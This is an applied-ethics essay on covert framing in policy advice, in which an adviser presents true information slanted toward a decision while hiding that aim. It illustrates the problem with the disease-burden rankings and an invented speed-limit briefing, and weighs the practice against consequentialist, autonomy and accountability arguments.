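# The ethics of covert framing in policy advice

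## What covert framing is and how it works

Covert framing occurs when an adviser presents true information to a policymaker in the way most likely to produce a particular decision, while hiding that purpose. Framing in general means choosing how to describe, group, order or compare true information, and everyone who writes a briefing does it. The adviser may be a civil servant, a scientific panel, a lobby group or a software tool that summarises evidence. The policymaker is whoever has the authority to decide, such as a minister, a president, a legislature or a town council.

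Covert framing grows out of a division of labour between policymakers, who have the authority to decide, and specialists, who have the relevant knowledge. There is seldom time to pass on all of that knowledge, and the philosopher Schroeder adds, in *An Ethical Framework for Presenting Scientific Results to Policy-Makers*, that it is not clear whether policymakers may legitimately hand the decision itself to specialists. So the specialist has to summarise, and the policymaker, who usually lacks the time and training to work through the underlying data, cannot easily see what is missing.

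### One set of figures, several rankings

Schroeder's main example is a ranking of illnesses and injuries by how much harm they do. It comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, in which more than 2,300 researchers from over 130 countries estimate that harm in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. *Global, regional, and national disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) for 333 diseases and injuries* explains that the researchers calculate DALYs by adding the years people lose through early death to the years they live with a disability, weighted by its severity.

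In the ranking for 2016, ischaemic heart disease came first with 174.6 million DALYs and stroke second with 116.4 million. Road injuries came sixth and HIV/AIDS tenth. Cancer does not appear in the top fifteen because the team ranked cancers separately by site, with lung cancer 19th, liver cancer 32nd and stomach cancer 36th. Together, though, cancers accounted for 213.2 million DALYs that year, nearly all through early death, according to *Global, Regional, and National Cancer Incidence, Mortality, Years of Life Lost*. *Disparities in the incidence, mortality and disability-adjusted life years* puts the total at 252 million for 2021.

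Both presentations are true. Heart disease accounted for more DALYs than any single cancer, and cancer as a whole accounted for more than heart disease. Schroeder points out that grouping the cancers together would put them at the top, which is right if the other categories stay the same. But heart disease and stroke are both circulatory diseases, and together they account for 291 million DALYs, so grouping them as well would put cancer back below them. The study's classification has four levels, from 3 very broad groups of causes to 276 narrow ones, and the answer to "what is the world's biggest health problem?" depends a good deal on how one groups the causes. Schroeder thinks the decision to split the cancers probably affected millions or billions of dollars of health funding, but does not trace any particular sum.

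It is hard to see how the researchers could have avoided the choice by being neutral. Schroeder argues that picking out what is important, useful or relevant requires some idea of what matters, which is already a value. Publishing everything does not help a minister who has no time to read it all. Giving both versions of a fact does not quite remove the problem either, because one has to come first, and order also affects choices. An adviser who resolved never to frame anything would have to stop advising, so the wrong cannot lie in framing itself.

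Some defenders of nudges (changes in how a choice looks that steer people without removing any options) argue that because some frame is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds that a passenger on a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into others, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, a paper mainly about doctors and patients, replies that the example only rules out harmful bumps. It argues that a passenger who must bump somebody should do it harmlessly or helpfully, and that a doctor who must use some frame should use the one that serves the patient's own goals. Even if this is right about doctors, it overlooks that an official who must use some frame can still be open about why she picked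 it.

The disease ranking shows why the reason for a framing matters. Christopher Murray and colleagues, who lead the study, wrote in 2012 that they had grouped disorders by their significance for health programmes. Schroeder explains that speed limits and road repairs prevent many kinds of road injury at once, whereas screening and treatment mostly target one kind of cancer, so a ministry choosing between programmes needs separate figures for each cancer. Schroeder first presents the ranking as a puzzle but ends up endorsing it because it helps policymakers make an informed decision.

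The researchers could have produced the same table with a different motive. They might have split the cancers because their friends worked in road safety and their rivals in cancer research. Or, with a kinder motive, they might have grouped all the complications of premature birth together because they thought the world neglected mothers and infants. Schroeder would be surprised to see scientists openly admit even to the kinder motive, and takes this as a sign that many of them think it improper. A minister reading the table could not tell which motive the researchers had.

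### The main techniques

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A transport minister has to decide whether to lower the speed limit in towns from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. The official who writes his briefing wants the lower limit and has at least six ways to make the minister more likely to choose it.

| Technique | What the official does |
|---|---|
| Grouping | Adds the deaths of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians into one large figure, and splits the cost of the scheme across four budgets |
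| Gain or loss wording | Writes that keeping the present limit costs 40 lives a year, rather than that the lower limit would save 40 |
| Choice of baseline | Compares this year's deaths with the safest year on record, so that an ordinary year looks like a surge |
| Selective omission | Leaves out that buses ran late in the town that tried the new limit, knowing that the minister cares about buses |
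| Option rigging | Offers three choices: do nothing, ban private cars from every town centre, or lower the limit |
| Overstated certainty | Gives the figure of 40 lives flatly, when the estimate runs from 5 to 75 |

Overstating certainty is the technique closest to saying something false, and an official who writes that the limit "will" save 40 lives has arguably done so. Wording an outcome as a gain or a loss is the furthest from it, since both versions report the same fact. Even so, patients are predictably more willing to accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% death rate.

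People use most of these techniques without any hidden purpose. One such technique is the choice of baseline. Saying that something doubles a risk compares the new risk with the old one, so it can describe a very large rise, from 0.2 to 0.4, or a tiny one, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Schroeder cites a proof by Sprenger and Stegenga that, on standard assumptions in decision theory, relative risk is typically irrelevant to a rational choice between policies, while the absolute difference is relevant. Many scientists still prefer relative figures because readers understand and remember them more easily, and they would readily give that reason.

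A 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, shows a similar problem with how certainty is presented. Its scientists could estimate three sources of sea-level rise but had no model for a fourth, the sliding of ice sheets into the sea, so they gave a range for the first three only. In one scenario, that range was 0.18 to 0.38 metres by the end of the century. The missing source might have added anything from nothing to several metres, which made the upper figure almost useless to a town planning a sea wall, though the lower figure was of some use. The panel stated the omission beside the numbers, so the framing wasn't covert, but bad framing can do a lot of damage even when nobody intends to mislead. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, whose criticism Schroeder adopts, thought it almost inevitable that some policymakers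 would use the range anyway.

### Lying, misleading, manipulation and open advocacy

If the official writes that deaths in the trial town fell by 30% when she knows they fell by 3%, she is lying. If she truthfully writes that deaths fell in every town that lowered its limit, but leaves out that they fell just as fast everywhere else, the minister comes away with a false belief about what caused the fall. This is misleading, which means causing a false belief on purpose without saying anything false.

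Manipulation is a looser term, covering influence that works by faulty reasoning, false impressions or pressure. Philosophers disagree about which of these is essential. Open advocacy involves none of them. The official writes that she favours the lower limit and why, and the minister reads the rest of her note with that in mind. The political scientist Roger Pielke contrasts this with "stealth issue advocacy", which is promoting a policy while claiming only to report the science.

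*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* holds that framing cannot, by definition, deceive, because the gain and loss versions are logically equivalent. This is plausible for survival and death rates, although the paper acknowledges a dispute over whether the two wordings mean exactly the same thing. The argument does not apply to the other techniques. A top-fifteen list that splits cancer into separate types does not show the total cost of cancer, and a list of three options leaves out the fourth.

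### Three accounts of manipulation and one briefing note

Suppose the official sends the minister a note in which every sentence is true. She writes that the present limit causes about 40 deaths a year and offers the three options above, but she leaves out the late buses. If the minister reads the note carefully and lowers the limit, has the official manipulated him?

One family of accounts says that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means the official did not manipulate the minister, who thought hard about what he read. The clear cases are things like subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it. A looser version, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend, treats manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. That fits the buses but fits the option list less well, since the minister can see the list and could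 ask for a fourth choice, though he cannot see why it has only three. Other writers, among them Belohrad and Whitfield, locate the concealment in the manipulator's intentions, which covers the option list too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that plenty of manipulation hides nothing. A teenager nagging for a new phone, for example, is open about what she wants. This is a serious problem for a general definition of manipulation but matters little here, because nobody would call nagging covert framing.

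The legal scholar Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Wording a problem to provoke a desired response counts, but less than trying to bypass deliberation altogether. By this measure, the loss wording in the official's note is mildly manipulative. Leaving out the buses is harder to classify, because the minister reflected fully but lacked information. But Sunstein also says that the problem arises when people can justly complain that they had no fair chance to decide for themselves, and that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards often distinguishes manipulation. A minister who later learned about the buses would probably feel more betrayed than one who learned about the wording, and that difference seems justified.

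On the trickery accounts, manipulators get people to adopt something faulty: a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or too much attention to a minor point. The option list qualifies if it leaves the minister thinking he has only three options. Claudia Mills and, in his early work, Robert Noggle judge what is faulty by the manipulator's own standard, whereas Jason Hanna looks to what really is faulty. If the official sincerely thinks that the late buses do not matter, then by her own standard she improves the minister's thinking by not telling him about them. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* makes much the same argument about doctors: a doctor who uses the survival rate to bring a patient to the true belief that surgery is right for her has not tricked her. This argument is weaker when applied to the official, because the minister also believes that his briefing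 includes what she knows he would want to hear. She knows that this belief is false, and her plan depends on it.

The pressure accounts treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The official's note attaches no penalty to saying no, so these accounts do not apply to it. They would apply if she added that the newspapers will blame the minister personally for the next child who dies. Most writers who stress pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people, so the official may still be manipulating the minister without it.

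Noggle has recently tried to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition by treating them as ways of inducing a mistake, but some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many purposes in applied ethics, settling the definition matters less than finding the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. In the official's note, the feature that prompts the complaint is the hidden purpose.

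### Sound reasons with facts held back

A conscientious official might well defend leaving out the buses. She thinks that the delays were a teething problem and that a new timetable would cure them. She also expects the minister to seize on them and reject a policy that will save lives. Mentioning them, as she sees it, would make his judgment worse. The philosopher Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives this behaviour a name and five conditions, all of which have to hold. Applied to the official, they are:

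1. She aims to persuade the minister of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of a true fact or argument that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave such things out.

The adviser gives the minister true premises and sound inferences for a conclusion she holds herself, so her framing is rational. It is also manipulation, because she arranges what he knows, without his noticing, so that he reaches that conclusion.

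Putting the best evidence first does not count as deliberate suppression, and neither does running out of time. Burying a fact in the fine print does count if the aim is to suppress it. Breakey adds that shortage of time stops being an excuse in long or repeated exchanges, which matters for officials who may brief the same minister every week. If the official knows that the minister has already heard about the buses, she can fairly leave it to him to raise them.

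The listener's expectations matter just as much. Nobody expects a salesman or a campaigning politician to volunteer the case against what they are promoting, so they manipulate no one by leaving it out. The same is true of a lobbyist who announces her client. Mixed roles make this harder to judge. Breakey gives the example of a doctor, whom patients may expect to stick to the medical science but who also has a duty to tell them whatever they would find relevant. A minister's political adviser seems to be in a similar position. Everyone she works with knows that she has causes of her own, but the minister may reasonably suppose that she doesn't promote them when advising him in private. If he has reason to think so, she is not excused by having thought her role was obvious.

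Breakey's concept is narrower than covert framing. It excludes the cynic who argues for a policy she does not believe in. It also excludes describing outcomes as losses and placing favourable evidence prominently, although he allows that these two practices may be wrong for other reasons.

### A test of covertness

An honest briefing and a covertly framed one can be identical on the page, so a natural question for the adviser is whether she would be willing to tell the policymaker why she chose this frame. Schroeder's remark about what scientists would openly admit suggests this question. Breakey proposes a similar "sunlight test", which rational manipulation fails because it cannot work with the other person's understanding and consent. The disease researchers pass because they printed their reason, but the official fails because telling the policymaker "I left out the buses because you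 would have made too much of them" would defeat the purpose of leaving them out.

Someone can be willing to disclose a framing without having a duty to do so. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* describes a hypothetical furniture seller who says that 90% of his couches last more than five years, because he knows that this sells better than saying that 10% do not. The paper concludes that he has no obligation to explain his choice of words. That seems right for a shop, since customers know that he wants to sell them a couch, but a minister who believes the advice he is reading is neutral has no similar warning that it may be trying to persuade him.

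Under this test, tact can count as covert framing. Suppose that the minister is poor with numbers and sensitive about it. His official replaces a table of probabilities with a drawing of a hundred small figures, some of them shaded, and he weighs the options better as a result. If he asked her why, she would evade the question by citing house style. She fails the test, although she was not pushing him towards any decision. The test can be fixed by counting the framing as covert if the truth would weaken its pull towards one option, but not if the truth would only hurt his feelings.

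Testing whether an adviser would openly explain her framing can also fail in the opposite way, by missing slant, and this failure is harder to fix. Slant is a consistent lean in advice towards one kind of decision, whether or not anyone intended it. An official who has spent twenty years on road safety may honestly believe that the largest death toll is the clearest place to begin a note. She would explain this to anyone who asked, so she passes the test, but the minister gets a note that leans as far as one written to manipulate him. Questions about her motives will not reveal the slant. Somebody would have to read many of her notes together, or compare them with notes on the same decisions by people with different starting assumptions.

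## Whether good outcomes can justify it

The official who left the late buses out of her note did so to save lives. Suppose that she was right about the speed limit, that the minister lowered it because of her note, and that he never found out. If all that matters is how things turn out, it is hard to say what she did wrong. Her defence has four premises:

1. She knows better than the minister which decision is best.
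2. If she argued for it openly, he would decide otherwise.
3. If she frames her advice covertly, he will decide as she hopes.
4. The gain from the better decision exceeds all the costs of covert framing, including the risk that he finds out.

If all four are true, covert framing leads to a better outcome than honest advice. A consequentialist, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences, then has to accept that she should use covert framing.

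### What evidence the premises need

An adviser's confidence is poor evidence that she knows better. A track record would be stronger evidence if somebody had compared her past recommendations with what happened, including when ministers overruled her. Even a good record on crashes would cover only part of the question. Deciding how much bus delay to accept to save a life is a value judgment, and twenty years in road safety do not make her an authority on it.

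An adviser who claims that open argument would fail usually hasn't tried it. The best evidence would be that she had put the whole case to this minister and lost, or had watched colleagues lose with ministers like him. His reasons for refusing also matter. If he is short of time or bad at judging small risks, she may well know better than he does. But if he fully understands her case and cares more about buses, his refusal is not a mistake and doesn't show that she knows better.

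Experiments on officials would have to test whether covert framing would succeed, and the answer must account for ministers who expect slant and adjust for it. The harms are the hardest part to estimate because they depend on how often policymakers discover covert framing, and undiscovered cases leave no record.

In *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth*, the philosopher Director sets a similar test for lies by governments. An official may lie only if she is justifiably very confident that the threatened harm to the public is very high, that the lie would avert it, that the net benefit is large enough, and that lying would work substantially better than any permissible alternative. Director would apply the same test to misleading the public if, as some philosophers argue, misleading is morally equivalent to lying. He would also accept less confidence when the threat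 is catastrophic, so a lie with a 10% chance of preventing human extinction might pass. He thinks health officials can often tell that a threat is serious but can rarely know whether the other three conditions are met.

### Noble lies and esoteric morality

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes to bring up citizens to believe that they were born from the earth as members of a gold, silver or bronze class, and that a just life consists in doing what suits their nature. Only the philosopher-rulers know that this is a myth, or "noble lie", according to the summary in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer 2013), the Polish version of *Secrecy in consequentialism*. The rulers may tell the lie because they know what is good for the city and the citizens do not. The official makes a more modest version of the same claim to know better. But unlike Plato's rulers, the official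 has not been given the job of ruling and is deceiving the person who has.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, gave the idea its modern form. Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge outcomes by how much happiness they contain. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he argues that whether an act is right can depend on how many people will know about it. It may be right to do and privately recommend something that it would be wrong to advocate in public, or to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. With perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend to anybody. He reasons that breaking a moral rule may do some good but more harm by weakening the rule for everyone else. Sidgwick admitted that most people reject the idea that secrecy can make a bad act good.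 He thought it useful that they do, so he concluded that utilitarians should keep this doctrine, which philosophers call esoteric morality, fairly secret too.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend all of it. In one of their cases, a general must deal with a deserter who has two small children. The penalty is life in prison, but only one or two trusted people know what the man did. The general gives him duties behind the lines, orders him to tell nobody and has the records destroyed. If soldiers learned that fathers of small children could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, so the general acts rightly only if the secret is kept.

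John Rawls and Bernard Gert would rule out covert framing even when it leads to good outcomes, because they think moral principles have to be public. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this settles by definition whether a person may do something that has the best consequences only if it stays secret, when the question needs an argument. Brad Hooker objects that such paternalistic duplicity would be wrong even if it did the most good. But under his theory, people should follow the code whose general acceptance would have the best results, and he includes in that code a rule to prevent disasters. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that preventing a disaster may require deceiving people. They add that Hooker may count even a single death as a disaster, in which case that rule would cover much of what governments do, including setting a speed limit that saves 40 lives a year.

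Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after colonial governors who taught simple rules to the people they ruled and quietly exempted themselves. In an interview excerpted in Bet On It's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer agrees that the colonial attitude is objectionable but says that esoteric morality does not depend on it. He seems right about the general, who needn't think himself wiser than his soldiers. But the official's argument does depend on her thinking herself wiser than the minister, at least about speed limits. The general also hides his leniency so that other soldiers won't copy the deserter, while the official hides the buses from the minister, who has to make the decision.

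De Lazari-Radek and Singer allow someone to act in secret only if she is willing for anyone else to do the same, also in secret, in relevantly similar circumstances. So the official would have to accept that an equally confident treasury official could leave facts out of the same minister's briefing to keep the limit at 50. She might answer that the treasury official is wrong about the policy, but the treasury official would say the same about her.

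Their advice for real life is more cautious than their theory. They accept that a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save four others would be right to do it if he knew that nobody would find out. But real surgeons lack such knowledge and have weaknesses, so they think it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, that they should never consider it. Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), notes that the two accept strong consequentialist reasons for avoiding esoteric morality in most circumstances.

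Joe Walker, who interviewed Singer, said that the only noble lies he could think of had backfired on the liar, and wondered whether successful ones stay hidden. Singer was sure that some had worked but could not name one offhand. The known cases are a biased sample and probably make well-meant deception look worse than it is, but a defender of covert framing can't count hidden successes as evidence.

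### Falsehoods that educate

Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, offers a defence that fits advisers better, because it is about experts speaking to people who lack their knowledge, including policymakers. He argues that scientists may sometimes communicate something they know to be inaccurate, even when they could easily be more accurate, and conceal that they are doing so. The justification is that the audience ends up understanding the subject better, and he describes three ways this can happen.

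- **Simplification** removes some features so that others stand out. A graphic that gives the whole Earth one colour for each year's average temperature hides the fact that some regions cooled, but makes it easy to see how fast the planet is warming.
- **Exaggeration** enlarges the feature that matters. Scientists on a panel who disagree about sea-level rise may let the most common estimate stand as the panel's position. The public then overestimates how far they agree. But many people take disagreement as a sign of bad science, so the false impression may lead them to the true belief that the estimate has strong support.
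- **Familiarity** comes from turning research into a story, or from comparing something strange to something well known, as when people explain climate change by comparing the atmosphere to a greenhouse.

The ozone "hole" combined all three. In 1985 scientists discovered an unusually thin area of the ozone layer above the Antarctic. It was not literally a hole, and a referee objected to the word in the title of one important paper. But a NASA satellite image used single colours for wide ranges of measurements, which gave the thin area a sharp edge, and people easily understood the idea of a hole in a shield. Lepoutre, following the historian Sebastian Grevsmühl, credits the image with teaching the public about a real danger. The case is good evidence that an inaccurate picture can teach, but weaker evidence that anyone needed to be deceived, since Lepoutre has to imagine a version in which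 scientists insist that the hole is literal.

Lepoutre's permission comes with three sets of conditions. The audience must gain more understanding than it loses. There must be no honest way to achieve the same gain, which is more likely when the subject is complex and urgent, the public knows little about it and others are spreading misinformation. Finally, scientists should not be the only judges of whether they have met these conditions. He suggests that a committee of scientifically literate policy advisers, or of trained citizens chosen at random, could question a panel about its statements and blow the whistle if necessary.

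The official's note does badly on these conditions. The minister can question the official, who could explain in two sentences that the delays were a teething problem. Nobody else checked what she left out. A closer match to the situation Lepoutre has in mind would be an adviser who briefs a minister on climate science a week before a vote, when the minister has heard mostly from lobbyists who deny it. That adviser would still need someone to review her framing.

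Lepoutre does not defend Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. By Lepoutre's account, Fauci deliberately played down the effectiveness of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and later said he had done so partly to prevent a shortage among health workers. People who mainly wanted to avoid infection were left knowing less about how to do it. On one reading of the case, Fauci also used them as tools for protecting public health, which was his goal but not necessarily theirs. Educational falsehoods, by contrast, are supposed to help people pursue their own goals. Someone who learns that climate change is real can act on this whether she cares most about forests or industry. Lepoutre concedes that even these falsehoods bypass people's scrutiny, but thinks the gain in understanding can make up for it.

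By this standard, leaving out the buses resembles Fauci's statements more than the ozone image. The minister cares about buses, and the note leaves him less informed about them so that he will do what the official wants.

Director finds the evidence that health officials lied about masks compelling, but readers who do not can treat his argument as conditional on their having lied. To justify the lie, officials would have had to know that the public would buy up the supply, that hospitals would run short, and how the lie would affect trust in the long run. They also had honest alternatives, such as restricting sales to medical providers until the shortage ended or telling people to make masks out of cloth. He thinks officials often predict the public's behaviour badly. Early in the pandemic, for example, the World Health Organization warned that masks could give people a false sense of security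 and make them neglect hand washing. Yet reviews of similar measures, such as bicycle helmets and the HPV vaccine, had found no evidence that people offset the protection by taking more risks.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official is right about policy 70% of the time, and that a right decision is worth +100 and a wrong one −100. If the minister rejects her advice, nothing changes, so the value is zero. If he accepts it, the average value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. Open argument persuades the minister 40% of the time and covert framing 70%, so open argument is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 on average and covert framing 0.7 × 40 = 28, which is 12 more.

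If there is also a 10% chance that the minister finds out, covert framing is no longer worthwhile once exposure would cause a loss of more than 120, because a tenth of that loss exceeds the 12 gained. If, after catching her, he accepted her open arguments only 10% of the time instead of 40%, each later decision would lose 0.3 × 40 = 12, and ten such decisions would lose 120.

The result depends heavily on how often she is right:

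| How often the official is right | What covertness adds | Cost of exposure at which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 | 240 |
| 70% | 12 | 120 |
| 60% | 6 | 60 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

If an official is right only half the time, making her view prevail more often does no good on average, so any risk of damaging exposure makes covert framing a net loss. If she is right less than half the time, it does harm even when nobody finds out. An overconfident official who thinks she is right 90% of the time, but is right only 60% of the time, will accept a risk four times as large as she should.

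The example also favours covert framing by assuming that the minister is as likely to accept her open argument when she is wrong as when she is right. This is false if he can tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose that he accepts her advice 52% of the time when she is right and 12% of the time when she is wrong, which still averages 40%. Open argument is then worth 0.7 × 0.52 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.12 × 100 = 32.8, because he rejects most of her mistakes. Covert framing is still worth 28, because it makes him as likely to accept her mistakes as her good ideas. Open argument therefore does better even if covert framing has no chance of being exposed. Covert framing does better if his prejudices make him more likely to reject her advice when she is right, and officials who use it presumably believe that their minister is like this.

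### Replies that accept the same standard

Some writers who judge acts by their outcomes still reject most well-meant deception. Richard Chappell's *Moral Misdirection* is about how true statements can do harm. His first example is a man who shares every news story about violent crime by immigrants and none about anyone else's crimes. Each story is true, but his readers come to believe something false that matters much more. Chappell's standard is the "importance-weighted accuracy" of an audience's beliefs, which misdirection predictably lowers, even when the speaker is only careless. He makes the same complaint about governments that suspended some COVID-19 vaccines because of uncertain side effects. Their statements about the risks were true but led people to underestimate the much greater danger of staying unvaccinated.

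The official could defend herself with this standard. Chappell allows simplifications that help people understand what is important, even if they end up with some false beliefs, and the official considers a few late buses unimportant. His reply to her fails unless importance must be judged by the minister's priorities, and he says only that judgments of importance are open to dispute. She would still have done better to follow his advice about vaccines than to stay silent. He wanted health agencies to mention the side effects alongside the greater risks of COVID-19, and she could have mentioned the late buses and explained why they should not determine the decision.

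Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, objects mainly because of the risk of exposure. He notes that many people who were sure they wouldn't be caught were wrong, and that altruists have more to lose than most, because a crime by an advocate may discredit a whole movement as well as bring punishment. Duck of Minerva's *The Noble Lie* (2020) similarly argues that an economist who deceives the public for its own good undermines the authority of every expert in the field. Its main example is Ben Bernanke's reassurances to Congress in 2007, although the post gives no evidence that he disbelieved them when he gave them. If the minister caught one road-safety official and stopped trusting all of them, the loss could easily exceed 120.

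This objection weakens as detection becomes less likely. If there is a 1% chance that anyone notices the missing buses, the loss from exposure has to exceed 1,200 before the expected loss outweighs the gain from covert framing. Tomasik notes that lying is very common, which suggests that it benefits liars, and he admits that his answer to this problem is incomplete. He is also more lenient about omission than about lying. He thinks it is good to mention relevant evidence against one's position, but does not think people have to go out of their way to publicise it.

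In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offers a rule for cases where detection is unlikely. When he compares his options, he pretends that choosing one causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to pass on a friend's secret, he considers the loss of never having heard it, because a friend who knew he would pass it on would probably not have told him. To apply this rule, the official would imagine a minister who knows that she leaves out facts when she expects him to misuse them. He would have read her note with suspicion or asked somebody else to write it, so she would have gained little by leaving out the buses.

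Christiano acknowledges that other people do not automatically learn what he chose. They judge him by past dealings, his reputation, their experience of similar people, their reading of his character and their guesses about how he thinks. He argues that all of these are affected by what kind of person he really is, so he can make roughly the right decisions by pretending that everyone knows what he chose. He also argues that people react more strongly to misconduct that they had little chance of noticing. If Alice has a 5% chance of catching Bob when he cheats her, she needs a penalty ten times as large to deter him as she would if she had a 50% chance. She also has about a tenth as many cases to learn from, so each one changes her opinion of him more.

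A harsher reaction can make up for rare detection only up to a point. If a minister would already dismiss an official at a 50% chance of detection, he cannot punish her ten times as hard at 5%. Christiano treats the case where nobody could ever find out as very unusual, because the behaviour would have to be invisible in every way at once. But a covertly framed note can look exactly like an honest one, and a minister who meets his officials only occasionally may have little else to judge them by. Some of Christiano's reasons also depend on a contested decision theory, in which a choice matters partly for what others could have predicted about it, as well as for what it causes.

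A commenter on the post objects that an ideal utilitarian would include any damage to trust in the calculation, and that Christiano has not shown his rule to be the best one for people who fall short of that ideal. Christiano replies that he did argue for it, though he grants that the arguments "aren't totally tight". Six years later he still broadly endorsed the rule but was less sure about the whole subject. He also thought his attempts to justify ordinary moral norms purely by their consequences had involved some motivated reasoning.

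One of Tomasik's arguments against deception applies even if the deception is never discovered. Altruists who want to deceive people tend to assume that their opponents are biased or uninformed. But the opponents may have good reason to hesitate, and their resistance may stop the altruist from doing something harmful. Tomasik therefore thinks people should be very sure they are right before they deceive others or even leave out crucial information. By hiding the buses, the official also loses the chance to hear that another town tried the new timetable and the delays continued. Tomasik acknowledges that this argument has limits, because opponents sometimes are less rational, and sometimes they have different values rather than different beliefs about the facts.

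The consequentialist objection to covert framing has little force against an official with an independently checked record of good judgment, whose minister has a known blind spot and whose notes nobody will ever compare with the evidence. There are probably few such officials, and many more who wrongly believe they meet these conditions. But it is hard to see how a consequentialist could object to a note from an official who did meet them. Anyone who still thought the note wrong would have to appeal to something she owes the minister or the public regardless of the outcome.

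## Whether it wrongs the policymaker and the public

The minister relied on the official to tell him whatever he would want to know, and she used that reliance to make the decision herself. Even if the lower limit saves as many lives as she hoped, he can object to how she treated him. The people he represents may have a stronger complaint, because he was deciding on their behalf.

### Autonomy in office

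Autonomy is a person's claim to run her life by her own judgment. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although they disagree about which influences are manipulative. If a surgeon manipulates a patient into an operation, he cuts into her body without her valid consent.

A patient may refuse an operation for a silly reason or for none, and the surgeon has to accept it. But a minister who rejected a speed limit because he disliked the colour of the signs would be abusing his office, since he has the power to decide only so that he can serve other people. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a similar point about voters in "Murderers at the Ballot Box", a chapter in Crookston, Killoren and Trerise's *Ethics in Politics* (2017). He argues that people may have a right to harm themselves, but that voting is "more like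 choosing for everyone".

Like any colleague, the minister still has a claim that nobody should try to shape his beliefs behind his back. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, a study of the excuses that lawyers, politicians and officials give for harming people, holds that anyone who burdens another person owes that person reasons she would accept if she were reasonable. A good overall result is unlikely to meet that standard. The minister might accept "you would have made too much of the buses" from somebody he had asked to filter his reading, but he never asked the official to do that.

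The adviser might reply that ministers expect officials to slant their advice. But Applbaum distinguishes expecting deception from consenting to it, and thinks that expectation alone justifies very little. This counts somewhat against Breakey's account, under which an adviser does not manipulate a listener who has good reason to expect omissions. A cynical minister who assumes that all his officials leave things out has not agreed to the omissions, although he is harder to mislead because he will ask more questions.

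Suppose the minister's party won the last election partly by promising reliable buses. Voters chose someone with those priorities, and an official they didn't elect and can't vote out replaced those priorities with her own. Skerker (2018), in *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority*, observes that citizens are supposed to hold officials accountable by monitoring them and voting on them regularly, so popular self-government seems to require transparency. He is writing about national security, where governments keep secrets from the public. The official keeps her secret from the public's representative as well, so the person best placed to supervise her cannot do so.

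Members of the public would not all have the same complaint, though. If an honest note would have failed, the 40 people the lower limit saves each year have good reason to be glad she didn't write one. They probably care little about a bus passenger's right to a well-informed minister. There is a real difference between the two groups, because people endangered by a bad decision can fight it in public, whereas the passenger doesn't know he has anything to fight. But that difference would not much comfort someone who would have died without the lower limit.

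### Deciding without answering for it

The law gives the decision about the speed limit to the minister. The official takes over part of that decision when she frames her advice covertly, but she leaves him with all of the responsibility. When he defends the new limit in the legislature, a member might ask whether buses ran late in the trial town. If he replies that he knows of no delays, he will mislead the legislature without realising it, and he will have to explain himself if the truth comes out.

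Unelected officials properly make many decisions of their own. Schwab (2023) argues in *A Theory of Leadership and Its Applications* that no body of law can cover every case, so officials have to fill the gaps, often where nobody knows the right answer, nobody cares, or nobody can agree. Schwab asks them to make themselves accountable by accepting the risk of the decision, dedicating themselves to the public and the institution, and identifying and ranking their priorities. If the law had left the speed limit to the official, she could have met this standard by writing that she put lives above punctual buses and would answer for that choice. Instead she secretly ranked the priorities in a decision that belonged to the policymaker, and he carried the risk.

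It is less clear how far an official must defer to the person in charge. Wendel (2017), in *Government Lawyers in the Trump Administration*, holds that a US president is entitled to have the executive branch respect and carry out his policies, and that its lawyers must pursue his lawful objectives. Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, describes two opposite views of officials who resist, one treating them as an unaccountable "deep state" and the other as a benevolent check on an overly powerful president. Even the second view gives little support to covert framing, because a president can see and respond to a court ruling or a vote in Congress, but not to a fact that his adviser has left out.

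Brennan distinguishes legitimacy, which is a government's moral permission to make and enforce rules, from authority, which is its power to give people a duty to obey. He reports that most philosophers who work on the question now think governments have at most legitimacy, not authority. If governments lack authority, the official doesn't owe the minister deference simply because the minister governs.

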